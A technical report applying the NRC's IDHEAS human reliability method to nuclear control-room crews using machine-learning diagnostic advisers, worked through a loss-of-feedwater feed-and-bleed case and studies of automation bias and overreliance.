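# Applying the IDHEAS cognitive failure modes to operators who read machine-learning advice

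## The method, the adviser and the case used throughout

Human reliability analysis (HRA) estimates how likely people are to fail at a defined task in a defined situation. Engineers use it where missing an alarm or operating the wrong valve can lead to disaster. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, has its own family of HRA methods, the Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS). An analyst using IDHEAS breaks one task, such as starting emergency cooling, into the kinds of mental work it requires, then estimates how likely each kind is to fail given the conditions in the control room.

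Researchers are building software that learns from plant data and shows operators a diagnosis, a forecast or a recommended step. Operators read the output of this learned advisory system, or adviser, and decide what to do; the adviser does not act on the plant. Operators can therefore fail in new ways, by trusting a wrong diagnosis or dismissing a right one. IDHEAS may not cover every such error, and its list of conditions may not include what makes these errors likely.

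### Human failures in a risk model

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a model of how equipment failures and human failures combine into accidents, with a probability for each. According to the NRC's *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)* (2021), a PRA addresses what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. Analysts start from a disturbance, such as a sudden reactor shutdown, and branch at each point where a safety system or an operator has to act. Some branches end in damage to the reactor core.

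The PRA represents operators' failures as human failure events. Each is a failed human action modeled as a single event, alongside equipment failures such as pumps that do not start and valves that stick. The main example here comes from the NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022) and is described in the risk model as "Operators fail to initiate feed and bleed cooling". The probability that an analyst assigns to a human failure event is called the human error probability.

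Most human failure events are errors of omission, in which the crew does not do something it should have done. The NRC also wants analysts to look for errors of commission, in which people do something harmful. An operator who switches off the wrong pump because two switches sit close together commits both, since the pump that should have stopped keeps running and a needed one stops.

NRC staff use these numbers to review changes to a plant's licence and to judge how serious an inspection finding is. Chang, Xing and DeJesus Segarra, in *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis*, explain that the NRC's older method, SPAR-H, sometimes left an analyst with one option that was too optimistic and another that was too conservative, and that the two could lead to different regulatory decisions. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision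 Making*, cite estimates that human failure is responsible for 50 to 90 percent of accidents, depending on the industry, but warn that the label "human error" tends to hide the deeper reasons why systems fail. HRA is most useful when it identifies those reasons, which is why so much of IDHEAS concerns the conditions around the operator.

### From a literature review to a working method

In 1995 the NRC adopted a policy of using PRA more widely, and it has worked on HRA ever since. It counts about 50 HRA methods worldwide. In 2006 the agency's commissioners told their standing panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, to work with the staff towards a single model, or at least guidance on which model to use when. The staff then compared the predictions of existing methods with what crews did in simulators. Results varied with the method and the analyst, and performance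 varied from crew to crew. Two of the causes were weak guidance on how to describe a situation before quantifying it and a poor understanding of the conditions that affect performance. The accident at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011 gave the NRC a further reason to do this work, and to consider how people act in severe conditions.

The IDHEAS documents start with a literature review, the NRC's *Cognitive Basis for Human Reliability Analysis* (NUREG-2114, 2016). Its team read thousands of papers and reports, focusing on experienced crews who follow procedures, and sorted the findings under five mental functions. The general methodology, IDHEAS-G, followed in May 2021 as NUREG-2198. It contains the full model of cognition and guidance for building methods for particular uses. IDHEAS-ECA is one such method, with ready-made tables of numbers and a software tool. The NRC staff issued an early version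 in February 2020, before IDHEAS-G was final, and replaced it with NUREG-2256 in October 2022.

The fifth function in the 2016 review was teamwork in general. In IDHEAS-G and IDHEAS-ECA, it is interteam coordination, which covers only dealings between separate teams, such as the control room crew and operators out in the plant. Communication within a crew now falls under whichever other function it serves. For example, if a supervisor persuades a colleague to believe the adviser, any resulting error counts as one of understanding or decisionmaking.

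Chang and colleagues report that the advisory committee eventually found that IDHEAS-G and its offshoots satisfied the 2006 request, and called the staff's work "a herculean task". The committee had guided the staff during development, so its verdict was not fully independent.

### A crew that has lost feedwater

A pressurized water reactor sheds its heat through steam generators, large heat exchangers in which hot reactor coolant boils a separate supply of water called feedwater. The fuel keeps giving off heat after a trip (a rapid shutdown of the reactor), so the steam generators still need water. When the main feedwater stops, an auxiliary feedwater system has to supply it.

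In the NRC's example, the reactor is running at power with a normal crew when it trips. Main feedwater isolates automatically. The auxiliary feedwater system is unavailable, but nobody in the control room knows this. The crew opens the emergency procedure for a reactor trip, which requires them to verify that auxiliary feedwater is reaching the steam generators, and none is. If they cannot restore either supply, and the water level in all the steam generators is low, they move to another procedure, FR-H.1, "Response to Loss of Secondary Heat Sink". The plant can reach that point 2 to 20 minutes after it loses main feedwater.

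Under FR-H.1, the crew keeps trying to get feedwater back, but must start feed and bleed cooling once the wide-range level falls below 27 percent in any three steam generators, or the pressure in the pressurizer (the tank that keeps the coolant under pressure) rises above 2,335 pounds per square inch. These values come from a Westinghouse plant with four coolant loops. Feed and bleed cools the reactor without the steam generators: high-pressure pumps push cold water into the reactor coolant system while the crew holds relief valves open to let hot coolant out. The crew has to stop the reactor coolant pumps, actuate safety injection, check the emergency pumps and valves, open the relief valves, and verify that coolant is leaving. Deliberately letting coolant out of the system meant to hold it is uncomfortable, and the NRC's analysts counted emotional stress among the conditions for the decision.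 If the crew fails to carry out feed and bleed, the risk model assumes core damage.

The timing is tight but workable. The crew has about 20 minutes after the cue to finish, and the analysts allow a range of 18 to 22. They expect noticing, understanding and deciding to take half a minute to 2 minutes and the manipulations 7 to 9 minutes, for a rounded total of 8 to 11 minutes.

### From the action down to a single gauge

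IDHEAS describes a human action in layers, and the feedwater case supplies an example of each.

The top layer is the action itself, which here is starting feed and bleed. Analysts divide an action into tasks and identify the critical ones, whose failure makes the whole action fail. The NRC advises using as few critical tasks as possible and splitting the action only where conditions differ between its parts. In the feedwater case, conditions stay the same from the cue to the last valve, so the whole action is one critical task.

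Every critical task needs one or more of five high-level mental functions, called macrocognitive functions. Each works through a series of smaller steps, called processors.

| Function | What it does | Its processors, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Noticing cues and gathering information | D1 form an idea of what to look for; D2 attend to the sources; D3 perceive and classify; D4 verify; D5 retain or communicate |
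| Understanding | Fitting information to a mental model to make sense of the situation | U1 select data; U2 select or adapt a mental model; U3 integrate the two; U4 verify and revise; U5 pass on the outcome |
| Decisionmaking | Choosing, planning and judging options | DM1 set up the way of deciding; DM2 manage goals and criteria; DM3 select data; DM4 decide; DM5 simulate or evaluate the decision; DM6 communicate and authorize it |
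| Action execution | Carrying out the decision on physical equipment | E1 assess the plan; E2 develop or modify the script; E3 prepare the means; E4 implement; E5 verify and adjust |
| Interteam coordination | Joint work between separate teams | T1 set up the teamwork; T2 manage information; T3 keep a shared picture; T4 manage resources; T5 plan joint activities; T6 implement commands; T7 verify and control |

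In the feedwater case, detection requires an operator to know to watch steam generator level and that the limit is 27 percent (D1), turn to the right indicators (D2), read them correctly (D3), have a colleague confirm the reading (D4), and tell the supervisor (D5). In the understanding function, the crew concludes from the low auxiliary flow and falling levels that the plant has lost its normal way of shedding heat. Decisionmaking in this case means choosing whether to take an action that the procedure already specifies.

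The processors rely on cognitive mechanisms, such as attention, vigilance and working memory, which work only within limits. The NRC takes working memory to hold roughly 7 to 11 items, so an operator who tries to keep more readings than that in mind will forget some.

Performance-influencing factors, the 20 conditions that change the chance of error, push a mechanism towards its limit. They concern the environment and situation (such as noise), the system (display design), the personnel (training) or the task (time pressure). A factor such as task complexity is too broad to score directly, so each factor has a set of attributes, which are specific, checkable ways it makes a task harder. One attribute of task complexity is detection with multiple competing signals. It applies to the feedwater crew because FR-H.1 requires them to track coolant pressure, coolant temperature, steam generator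 level, pressurizer pressure and auxiliary flow at the same time.

From the bottom up, the layers form a causal chain. Several competing signals load an operator's attention and memory, which makes the operator more likely to misperceive or misclassify a reading. Detection then becomes less reliable, and so do the critical task and the whole action.

Three of the 20 factors, called the base factors, set the starting probability of a failure. They are scenario familiarity, information availability and reliability, and task complexity. Each attribute of the other 17 factors has a weight that determines how much it raises that probability. All the attributes describe difficulties, so good conditions, including any help from an adviser, count only when they remove or soften an attribute.

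### Five failure modes, or many more

In IDHEAS-ECA, a cognitive failure mode is the failure of a macrocognitive function that a critical task needs. The five modes are failure of detection, understanding, decisionmaking, action execution, and interteam coordination.

IDHEAS-G has the same five failure modes at the top level and two finer levels beneath them. The middle level has 28 modes, one for the failure of each processor. At the lowest level, the NRC lists 16 detailed modes for detection, 10 for understanding, 17 for decisionmaking and a longer list for action execution. Interteam coordination has no detailed modes, partly because there is little data on how it fails.

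The NRC's staff wanted failure modes that cover every failure, do not overlap, respond to particular conditions, and leave something an observer can see. They used three levels because no single level does all of this. The top five modes cover every failure and, at least in theory, do not overlap, but they are coarse. The middle level is more specific, but it describes mental events that nobody can observe or count. The detailed modes are closer to visible behaviour, such as "key alarm not perceived" or "premature termination of data collection", in which people stop looking before they have reconciled the conflicts in what they know. The NRC offers these as a reference set for others to adapt.

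Both ends of this hierarchy are useful for analysing advice on a screen. If a crew copies down a wrong diagnosis, IDHEAS-ECA puts the error in a single category, failure of understanding, and provides a table of numbers for it. The detailed modes let an analyst record whether the crew left out data, picked the wrong mental model or stopped looking too early. These errors have different remedies, but IDHEAS-ECA provides no separate probabilities for them.

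### Two rules for choosing among the five

Under the NRC's procedure for choosing the failure modes of a critical task, analysts list the task's cognitive activities, match them to functions, check the match against the processors, and then look for double counting at the boundaries.

Under the first rule in IDHEAS-ECA, analysts choose failure modes by the nature of the task, not by the performance-influencing factors. If the crew must gather information to reach the goal, failure of detection applies, and better displays only lower its probability. In the feedwater case, the NRC therefore selects failures of detection, understanding, decisionmaking and action execution, although it rates most conditions as favourable. It leaves out interteam coordination because the control room crew does everything itself.

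When an adviser is added to the control room and the procedure still requires the crew to know the steam generator levels and act on them, the natural reading is that the task has not changed and the adviser is a new condition. But if the plant's owner rewrites the procedure so that the crew acts on the displayed diagnosis, reading and judging the advice becomes an activity within the task, and the analyst has to draw up the list again. The rule does not settle which reading to use, and the choice affects the rest of the analysis.

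Under the second rule, analysts assess each failure mode as if the earlier functions had succeeded. Failure of understanding means misjudging the situation after detecting the cues correctly. Failure of decisionmaking assumes a correct understanding, and failure of action execution assumes a right decision. For example, an operator might misread the levels, so the crew thinks the steam generators are healthy and nobody opens a relief valve. The analyst counts this as a single failure of detection, although understanding and action also seem to have gone wrong.

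Under IDHEAS, a crew that believes an adviser's wrong diagnosis and then chooses the procedure that fits it has failed at understanding. Its decision was sound given that diagnosis. A crew fails at decisionmaking only when it understands the situation correctly but still follows a wrong recommendation.

### What advisers do, and where they are

An adviser can do four things. It can name a plant state, usually by matching current readings to patterns from simulated faults. It can forecast a parameter, such as the time left before a level reaches its limit. It can recommend a procedure or a step within one. If it uses a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, it could also answer an operator's typed questions in text.

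A recent design shows how the first two look on a screen and how close they come to the third. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, describe a display for abnormal situations, before the reactor trips. The top diagnosis appears in a yellow panel with the number of the matching procedure. An operator who selects it sees other candidates with a confidence level for each. The display also shows the systems and variables behind the diagnosis, the procedure's entry conditions with their current values, a check on whether the instruments are working, and the time left before a trip. A separate module handles the choice of response. Cho and Lee offer several candidates instead of one confirmed answer because the symptoms of different faults overlap and the judgement is supposed to stay with the operator.

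Cho and Lee's design is meant for the control system of a commercial plant. They are cautious about the state of the field. Studies report high accuracy on predefined sets of events, but learned diagnosis can behave unpredictably in situations unlike its training data, is sensitive to faulty instruments, and can perform worse when it moves from simulator data to a real plant. For these reasons, they say that bringing AI into the field is widely regarded as a long-term effort.

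In mid-2026, diagnosis by machine learning was still mostly a matter of research and design. The evidence is a remark by two designers about their own field, which is much weaker than a count of plants. The remark is mainly about diagnosis, so it leaves open whether some control room already has a learned forecast or a text assistant at an operator's desk. It does imply that an analyst who wants to score errors made with advisers has little operating history to draw on. The NRC calls IDHEAS-ECA "technology neutral" and includes both analog and digital control rooms in its scope, but that describes the method's design, and using it with advisers will show whether the claim holds.

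### The same crew with an adviser

The NRC's example contains no adviser, so this report adds a hypothetical one for the feedwater crew. Its display is much like Cho and Lee's but also covers the minutes after a trip. It shows ranked diagnoses with confidence levels, the readings they are based on, whether each procedure's entry conditions are met, and the time left before the feed and bleed limit. All the ordinary gauges and procedures stay in place.

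When the advice is right, the display ranks a loss of heat removal first and shows that the conditions for FR-H.1 hold. The advice is wrong when a flow sensor sticks at a value indicating adequate flow and the software uses that reading, so the display shows an ordinary trip with auxiliary feedwater running. The crew sees the same false flow reading, but the falling steam generator levels contradict it. The crew can follow or reject the advice in either case, so there are four outcomes.

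If the advice is right, the crew follows it and nobody makes a mistake at the controls, feed and bleed starts in time. The adviser saves only a little time, because by the NRC's estimates noticing, understanding and deciding take at most 2 of the 8 to 11 minutes, and the adviser cannot operate the controls. Its larger benefit would probably come earlier, while the crew is still hoping to get feedwater back.

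Underreliance occurs when the crew rejects correct advice. The operators may do so because they saw false alarms from the same display last month, or because they are sure that an auxiliary pump will start at the next attempt. They can lose somewhere between 7 and 14 minutes after the cue before they no longer have enough time to complete the action.

Overreliance means following advice that is wrong. In this case, the crew stays in the procedure for an ordinary trip while the steam generators boil dry. One common explanation is automation bias, the tendency to let an automated output replace one's own search for and weighing of information. But a crew could also follow the wrong advice after conscientiously checking it against the stuck flow sensor and finding that the two agree.

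If the advice is wrong and the crew rejects it, the crew relies on the levels and starts feed and bleed. Even then, the crew loses some of the 7 to 14 minutes working out why the display disagrees with the gauges.

The human failure event depends only on whether the crew starts feed and bleed in time, so none of these four outcomes is itself that event. Operators who reject right advice can still succeed, because the gauges will still show them the cue, and operators who follow right advice can still open too few valves. When the display is right, a crew that follows it without checking anything else will do well, and the plant's record will not distinguish that crew from one that checked.

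## Detection: noticing the advice, and noticing what it leaves out

Someone on the crew must detect the software's advice before the crew can follow or reject it. Someone must also detect problems the software has not flagged, such as a falling steam generator level.

The NRC treats detection as an active search. Operators start with an idea of what they are looking for, and that idea guides their search even when an alarm sounds. An adviser can therefore change what a crew notices while every gauge is in place and working.

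### The five processors with an adviser in the room

At D1, an operator forms a mental model of what to detect. The feedwater crew gets most of this model from the procedure, but an operator who has used a good adviser for a year may also expect problems to appear as diagnoses in a yellow panel. The NRC lists a narrowly focused expectation among the limits of this mechanism because it leads people to miss other relevant information.

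At D2, the operator selects sources of information and attends to them. The operator can fail to focus on the expected signal, to stay focused on it, or to shift attention elsewhere. For example, the operator may be absorbed in the ranked diagnoses and not shift to the levels, or be absorbed in the levels and never look at the panel.

At D3, the operator perceives and classifies what a source shows. An adviser's output can resemble a reading, so an operator could mistake a forecast that a level will reach 27 percent in four minutes for a reading of 27 percent now. Operators already make errors of this kind with digital displays that have no adviser. Xiao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Interface-Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms*, studied 59 reported events at Chinese nuclear plants and found interface deficiencies in 42.6 percent. In their simulator trials,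 confusion over what a display meant accounted for 27.3 percent of interface-induced errors. These figures don't measure how often operators misread advice, but they are a reason to take D3 seriously.

At D4, the operator or a colleague checks the result. The NRC counts on peer checking and supervision to catch errors in detection. But if two operators read the same panel, their agreement confirms only what the panel shows.

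At D5, the operator remembers the result, records it or passes it on. An operator who tells the supervisor that auxiliary feedwater is running, without adding that this came from the adviser, presents a diagnosis as if it were an instrument reading. People may do this unknowingly. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of computerized aircraft fly scenarios in which they could make automation-related errors. When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there.

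### Three errors that can look alike

In the simplest error, the adviser shows a correct diagnosis and nobody notices it. The failure is at D2 if nobody looked at the panel and at D3 if somebody looked but did not register the message. The mechanism is information filtering, which weakens when a signal is not conspicuous enough or competes with many other conspicuous signals, as may happen after a reactor trip.

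Whether overlooking the panel counts as a failure of detection depends on the task. A crew that misses it but reads the steam generator levels and pressurizer pressure correctly has detected everything it needs and has lost only some help. If the plant's owner has rewritten the procedure so that the displayed diagnosis is the cue to act, overlooking the panel is a failure of detection.

Operators can also stop attending to the panel because it has shown them too many useless messages. On the night of the accident this looks like an overlooked message, but the cause began weeks or months earlier. The failure begins at D1, where the operator no longer counts the adviser among the things worth looking for, and D2 fails as a result. The closest limit on the NRC's list is a wrong or biased expectation. Vigilance probably matters too, since it weakens after a sustained period with no signal, and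 a long run of useless messages amounts to such a period. An operator who reads the message but dismisses it as another false alarm has detected it, so that error belongs to a later function.

The remaining error is to miss a plant indication because the adviser displayed nothing about it. The levels fall while the panel stays blank, and the operator does not look at the levels because they have come to rely on the panel for the first sign of trouble. The failure starts at D1, with a narrowly focused expectation, and carries over to D2. A long quiet spell also weakens vigilance. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight of AI systems, describes monitoring as a signal detection task in which people gather evidence from cues until they have enough to intervene. A blank panel provides no cue to start that process. Since the levels are the cue for feed and bleed, missing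 them is a failure of detection however the analyst defines the task.

The NRC cautions that its mechanisms overlap, so they explain a failure but do not classify it. When these errors count, an analyst using IDHEAS-ECA enters them all under one failure mode, although their remedies differ. A more conspicuous panel would help a crew that overlooks messages, but it would irritate a crew that has already seen too many and do nothing for a crew waiting for a message that never comes.

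### Reading a wrong message correctly

Suppose the flow sensor sticks and the adviser shows an ordinary trip with auxiliary feedwater running. An operator knows where to look, reads the panel accurately, has a colleague confirm the words and tells the supervisor. All five processors have worked, because detection ends when the operator has recognized and passed on what the source shows, whether or not it is true. The same goes for an operator who correctly reads the stuck flow gauge, and the NRC's tables accordingly give the information reliability factor no value for detection.

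The crew now holds a false belief. Since detection has succeeded, the NRC's rule about earlier functions makes that belief a failure of understanding.

The case is this clear only if the operator has also read the levels. The task requires them, so an operator who reads only the panel has failed at D2, even if the message is right. After a real event, an analyst would need to find out whether anyone looked at the levels. Interviews may not settle this, given what the pilots "remembered".

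A crew that never compares the message with the levels has arguably failed at understanding rather than detection, even though D4 includes verification. The NRC admits that the boundary between the two can be ambiguous, but in its own example, operators who have read their indicators correctly, cannot make sense of them and look for more information are engaged in understanding. A workable rule is to count rereading the panel to confirm its wording as detection, and comparing the message with the levels to check whether it is true as understanding.

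### An aid that missed six events

The best-known measurement of what people miss when an automated aid gives no alert predates machine-learning advisers. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published it in 1999, and Skitka describes the design in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students did a simplified flying task on a computer. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map, and pressed another when a gauge entered its red zone, where it stayed for ten seconds. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

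Over eight trials there were 100 events. The aid gave no prompt for six of them and a false prompt on six others.

| Events | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 with no prompt from the aid | missed 2.44 (41%) | missed 0.18 (3%) |
| 6 with a false prompt | obeyed 3.92 (65%) | had no prompt to obey |
| 88 with a correct prompt | answered 83.03 correctly | answered 71.85 correctly |
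| All 100 | 88.67 correct | 83.68 correct |

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives the same three rates from the published paper, 41, 3 and 65 percent. In one passage of the NASA report, Skitka also puts the aided students' accuracy on the six unprompted events at 65 percent. This looks like a mistake, because missing 2.44 of six events leaves 59 percent, and only that figure is consistent with the total of 88.67.

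Skitka scored an unprompted event as missed only if the student pressed nothing, and treated any press, even a wrong one, as a sign of noticing. The 41 percent is therefore close to a pure measure of detection failure. The 65 percent can't be read that way, because a student who obeyed a false prompt may never have looked at the gauge, or may have read it correctly and believed the aid anyway. Skitka gives both explanations, but under IDHEAS only a student who did not look, or did not take in the reading, has failed at detection. Students answered about 6 percent of the 88 correct prompts wrongly or not at all, so they overlooked at most that share of those messages.

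*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that when an AI system only advises, its errors are largely uncorrelated with human lapses of attention, so the pair is safer than the person alone. The students' totals fit this, since the aided group did better overall, but the results on the six unprompted events do not. If the aid's silence had had no effect on the students, the aided group would have missed about as many of those events as the unaided group, but it missed more than 13 times as many. The paper does allow that errors become dangerous once they are correlated, and here the aid's silence was enough to correlate them. A probabilistic risk assessment works event by event, so an adviser could improve a crew's average performance and still raise the error probability for an accident it fails to flag.

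These rates do not transfer to a control room. The students had ten seconds per gauge and no written procedure, whereas the feedwater crew has minutes and a procedure that instructs it to check the auxiliary flow. That instruction covers part of D1 and should reduce the effect, though nobody has measured by how much.

A second person is a weaker safeguard than one might expect. In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka compared 48 people working alone with 48 pairs. On average, they missed 1.85 of six unprompted events, and having a second crew member made no significant difference. Neither did an instruction to verify every prompt, the word "Verify" on the screen, or training about these errors. The training did reduce the number of false prompts people followed, from 3.84 of six to 2.59. The second student also had multiplication problems to do, so the pairs are a poor model of an alert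 supervisor, though perhaps a fair one of a busy colleague.

Professionals are susceptible too. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, although the experimenters had reminded them of five other signs of fire. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the message alone would not be enough. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But the researchers' attempt to make pilots feel accountable had no significant effect, so a plant could not count on instruction to make its operators feel that way.

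### Learned advisers in a simulated chemical plant

Recent experiments with learned systems come closer to a control room. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 87 people, mostly chemical engineering students, who ran a simulated formaldehyde plant in four groups. The first group had basic displays, the second had a system that filtered out less important alarms, the third also had on-screen procedures, and the fourth had all of this plus an AI adviser that detected faults early and listed recovery steps.

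In two simpler scenarios, a failed pressure control and a failed nitrogen supply, the group with the adviser reacted and recovered faster than the group that had everything except the adviser. In the third, a flood of alarms with a rising reactor temperature, the adviser's group acknowledged more alarms but did not differ significantly on any other measure. Amazu and colleagues found that alarm filtering significantly lowered the error rate in the alarm flood compared with the basic displays. The two comparisons used different baselines, so they do not show which tool is better. Both results fit the NRC's account of filtering, in which competing signals are the problem and another source of messages may not solve it. The minutes after a loss of feedwater probably resemble the alarm flood more than the simpler scenarios.

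*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), an earlier analysis from the same simulator, covers 47 people, some with the adviser and some without, and includes eye tracking. Operators with the adviser looked more at its suggestions and less at the procedures, opened fewer plant displays on average, and reported a lower task load and lower awareness of the situation. Both groups recovered the plant about equally well. Amazu and colleagues found no significant difference in displays opened in any scenario, so the evidence that attention narrowed comes mainly from the gaze data and the questionnaires.

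Reduced awareness did little harm to these operators' performance, perhaps because the experimenters treated the adviser's suggestions as optimal throughout. A test in which the adviser missed a fault, as Skitka's aid did six times, would have shown whether the operators were still watching the plant.

### Useless messages and ignored advice

There is less evidence on operators who ignore an adviser. Skitka's students underestimated their aid's reliability, guessing that it announced 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent. Students who thought the aid gave more wrong directions missed fewer unprompted events and obeyed fewer false prompts, with correlations of -0.35 and -0.44. Distrust may have made them check the gauges more, but students who watched the gauges closely would also have caught more of the aid's errors. The correlations are consistent with both explanations.

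False alarms might matter less to people who have not dealt with them. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated a system that looks for people near railway tracks. They marked it down for missing people who were easy to see and praised it for finding people so far away that participants could barely see them. The system raised no false alarms in that experiment, so participants did not experience the drawback of this sensitivity. A control room crew that has investigated several false alarms may judge the same sensitivity differently, and how the crew uses the panel may not match how they would rate it.

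Some people ignore good advice even without a history of useless messages. In the eye-tracking data from the formaldehyde plant, some participants worked only from the adviser, some compared it with the procedures, and some attended only to the procedures. Attending only to the procedures is harmless if they are sufficient, as they are for the feedwater crew. None of the plant experiments put operators through weeks of useless messages before showing them a correct one, so there is no measured rate at which a crew that has stopped looking misses correct advice.

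## Understanding: making a diagnosis when one is already on the screen

After a crew reads its gauges, it has to interpret the readings by fitting them to a mental model. The NRC uses "mental model" to mean a person's lasting knowledge of how the plant is built and how it behaves, gained from education, training and experience. The crew combines the readings with this knowledge to form a picture of the current situation, which can change from minute to minute while the knowledge stays much the same.

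Few plant conditions have their own gauge. If a tube breaks inside a steam generator, no single reading reveals it, and even the water level may look normal because the level control system compensates for the leak. An operator has to notice, for example, that the flow of feedwater no longer matches the flow of steam, and combine that with other signs such as radiation in the steam line. A machine-learning adviser combines these signs in software and displays a diagnosis. The operator then starts with that diagnosis and has to find out whether it is correct.

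### The five processors with a diagnosis on display

At U1, the operator assesses and selects data. People fail here when the data are out of date or incomplete, or when they focus on the wrong data. An adviser that lists the variables behind its diagnosis draws the operator's attention to variables chosen because they support that diagnosis. In the wrong-advice case, the list would include the false flow reading and might omit the falling steam generator levels.

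In a 1991 study at the OECD Halden Reactor Project in Norway, nuclear plant operators diagnosed disturbances on a full-scope simulator, with or without DISKET, an expert system that applied diagnostic rules. *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System* reports that the operators with DISKET made better diagnoses but searched directly and narrowly, while the others searched broadly. A narrow search saves time when the diagnosis is right, but a broad search is more likely to turn up the reading that contradicts a wrong diagnosis.

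At U2, the operator selects, adapts or develops a mental model, such as "ordinary trip" or "loss of heat removal". An adviser can help an operator who has no suitable model by naming a fault the operator has never practised. It can also cause anchoring, the tendency to favour the first option one sees or the first judgment one makes. In the NRC's sequence, the data come before the model, although people repeat the sequence several times. A diagnosis on the panel can reverse this order, so the operator starts with a model and then looks for data that fit it.

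An anchored misdiagnosis is a failure of understanding, although the NRC lists anchoring under decisionmaking, along with confirmation bias, the habit of seeking information that agrees with what one already believes. The decisionmaking failure mode assumes a correct understanding, which this crew does not have. Under understanding, the closest limit on the NRC's list is a mental model that people keep when they should reject it.

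At U3, the operator integrates the data with the mental model. Steam generator levels usually drop somewhat after a trip, so a feedwater crew that already believes in an ordinary trip can explain away the falling levels for a few minutes. The operators may have checked every relevant reading and still matched them to the wrong mental model. A correct adviser helps at this step because software can combine far more readings than working memory can hold.

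At U4, the operator verifies the outcome and repeats the earlier steps until the outcome is satisfactory. A displayed diagnosis can seem satisfactory from the start, so the operator never repeats the steps. Agreement alone can also raise confidence. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports on trainee radiologists who reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI system's output. (BI-RADS is the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks.) When they changed their rating, they gave several reasons about equally often, including that the system had pointed out something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the system more than their own first judgment. Similarly, a control room crew may become more confident because the panel agrees with it, without having checked anything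 further.

At U5, the operator passes the outcome on. People with different mental models can interpret the same situation differently, which gives a crew a chance to catch a mistake. If everyone has read the same panel, they may share one interpretation before anyone proposes another. *Some Empirical Insights on Diagnostic Performance of the Operating Crew*, which deals with computer-based control rooms, warns that a decision maker who judges the plant's state from abnormal information without consulting colleagues can reach a wrong conclusion. An adviser could make that consultation seem unnecessary.

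### A model of the plant and a model of the adviser

To judge a displayed diagnosis, an operator needs to know both the plant and the software. The NRC's definition of a mental model covers the physical and functional characteristics of systems, so it can include the software too. Most of what the operator needs to know about the software follows from the weaknesses that Cho and Lee describe.

It helps operators to know which events the developers trained the software on and which instruments it uses. If the developers' simulated losses of feedwater all ended with the auxiliary system starting as designed, the software has no example of the feedwater crew's accident. An operator who knows that the software and the flow gauge depend on the same sensor will see that their agreement is not independent confirmation.

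The operator also has to know what the confidence figure means. "92 percent" beside "ordinary trip" could mean that 92 percent of such diagnoses were right in testing, or it could be only a score relative to the other faults on the software's list. Many classifiers divide 100 percent among the events they were trained to recognize, so an event that is not on the list can still produce a high figure for one that is. An operator who treats such a score as the chance that auxiliary feedwater is running has failed at understanding, despite reading the panel correctly and perhaps knowing the plant perfectly.

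Sassen, Buiël and Hoegee (1994), in *A laboratory evaluation of a human operator support system*, pointed out that a diagnosis aid could overload operators by giving them one more system to understand and check, or leave them with too little to do if they simply followed it. They built such an aid for a simulated nuclear plant and compared its users with a control group that used a model of an ordinary control room. The aided operators did better on malfunctions that had multiple causes or that they had not practised. In that laboratory, at least, the aid's help on the hardest problems outweighed the extra burden.

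Operators will form part of their mental model of the adviser by using it. In *Trustworthiness and Trust*, a literature review for Idaho National Laboratory, Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025) explain that a person's existing mental model of an automated system sets their initial trust, which they then adjust as they see how reliable it is and what errors it makes. But crews would see the adviser mostly in routine disturbances and simulator exercises, which are probably the situations it handles best. They could come to see it as reliable without learning where it fails.

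People may not notice how accurate an adviser is. In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) had thirty people diagnose spacecraft faults in three groups, each working with an AI agent of high, medium or low accuracy. Accuracy affected people's performance and their confidence in their answers, but it had no significant effect on their trust in the agent. With so few people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in trust. Still, the result gives little reason to hope that operators will work out an adviser's reliability on their own in a few sessions.

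### Dropping the failure mode

According to the NRC's guidance for IDHEAS-ECA, failure of understanding "is not applicable if no integration is required for the critical task". An analyst could reason that once the panel displays the plant's state, the crew only has to read it, which is detection. The analyst could then drop failure of understanding from the list of failure modes.

This lowers the estimated error probability. IDHEAS-ECA combines the failure modes of a critical task with one term for each mode that applies. For the feedwater crew, the formula is:

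P(task) = 1 − (1 − P_detection) × (1 − P_understanding) × (1 − P_decisionmaking) × (1 − P_execution)

If each mode had an illustrative probability of 0.001, the task's error probability would be about 0.004 with all four modes and 0.003 with the understanding mode left out.

The larger problem is that, once the analyst drops the understanding failure mode, the analysis leaves out an error the crew can still make. If the crew correctly reads a false diagnosis and believes it, they have failed only at understanding, and no other failure mode covers that. The analysis therefore treats the error as impossible just when nobody is checking the diagnosis any more.

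There is still a serious case for dropping the mode. If the plant's owner rewrote the procedure to send the crew to FR-H.1 whenever the panel shows a loss of heat removal, the crew would select no data, choose no model and integrate nothing. The NRC's own check against the processors would then not support the mode, and an analyst who kept it would be estimating how often crews fail at something they never attempt. Operators already use computed values this way. Control rooms can display the coolant's margin to boiling, which a computer calculates from temperature and pressure, and nobody expects an analyst to count the crew's failure to redo the calculation.

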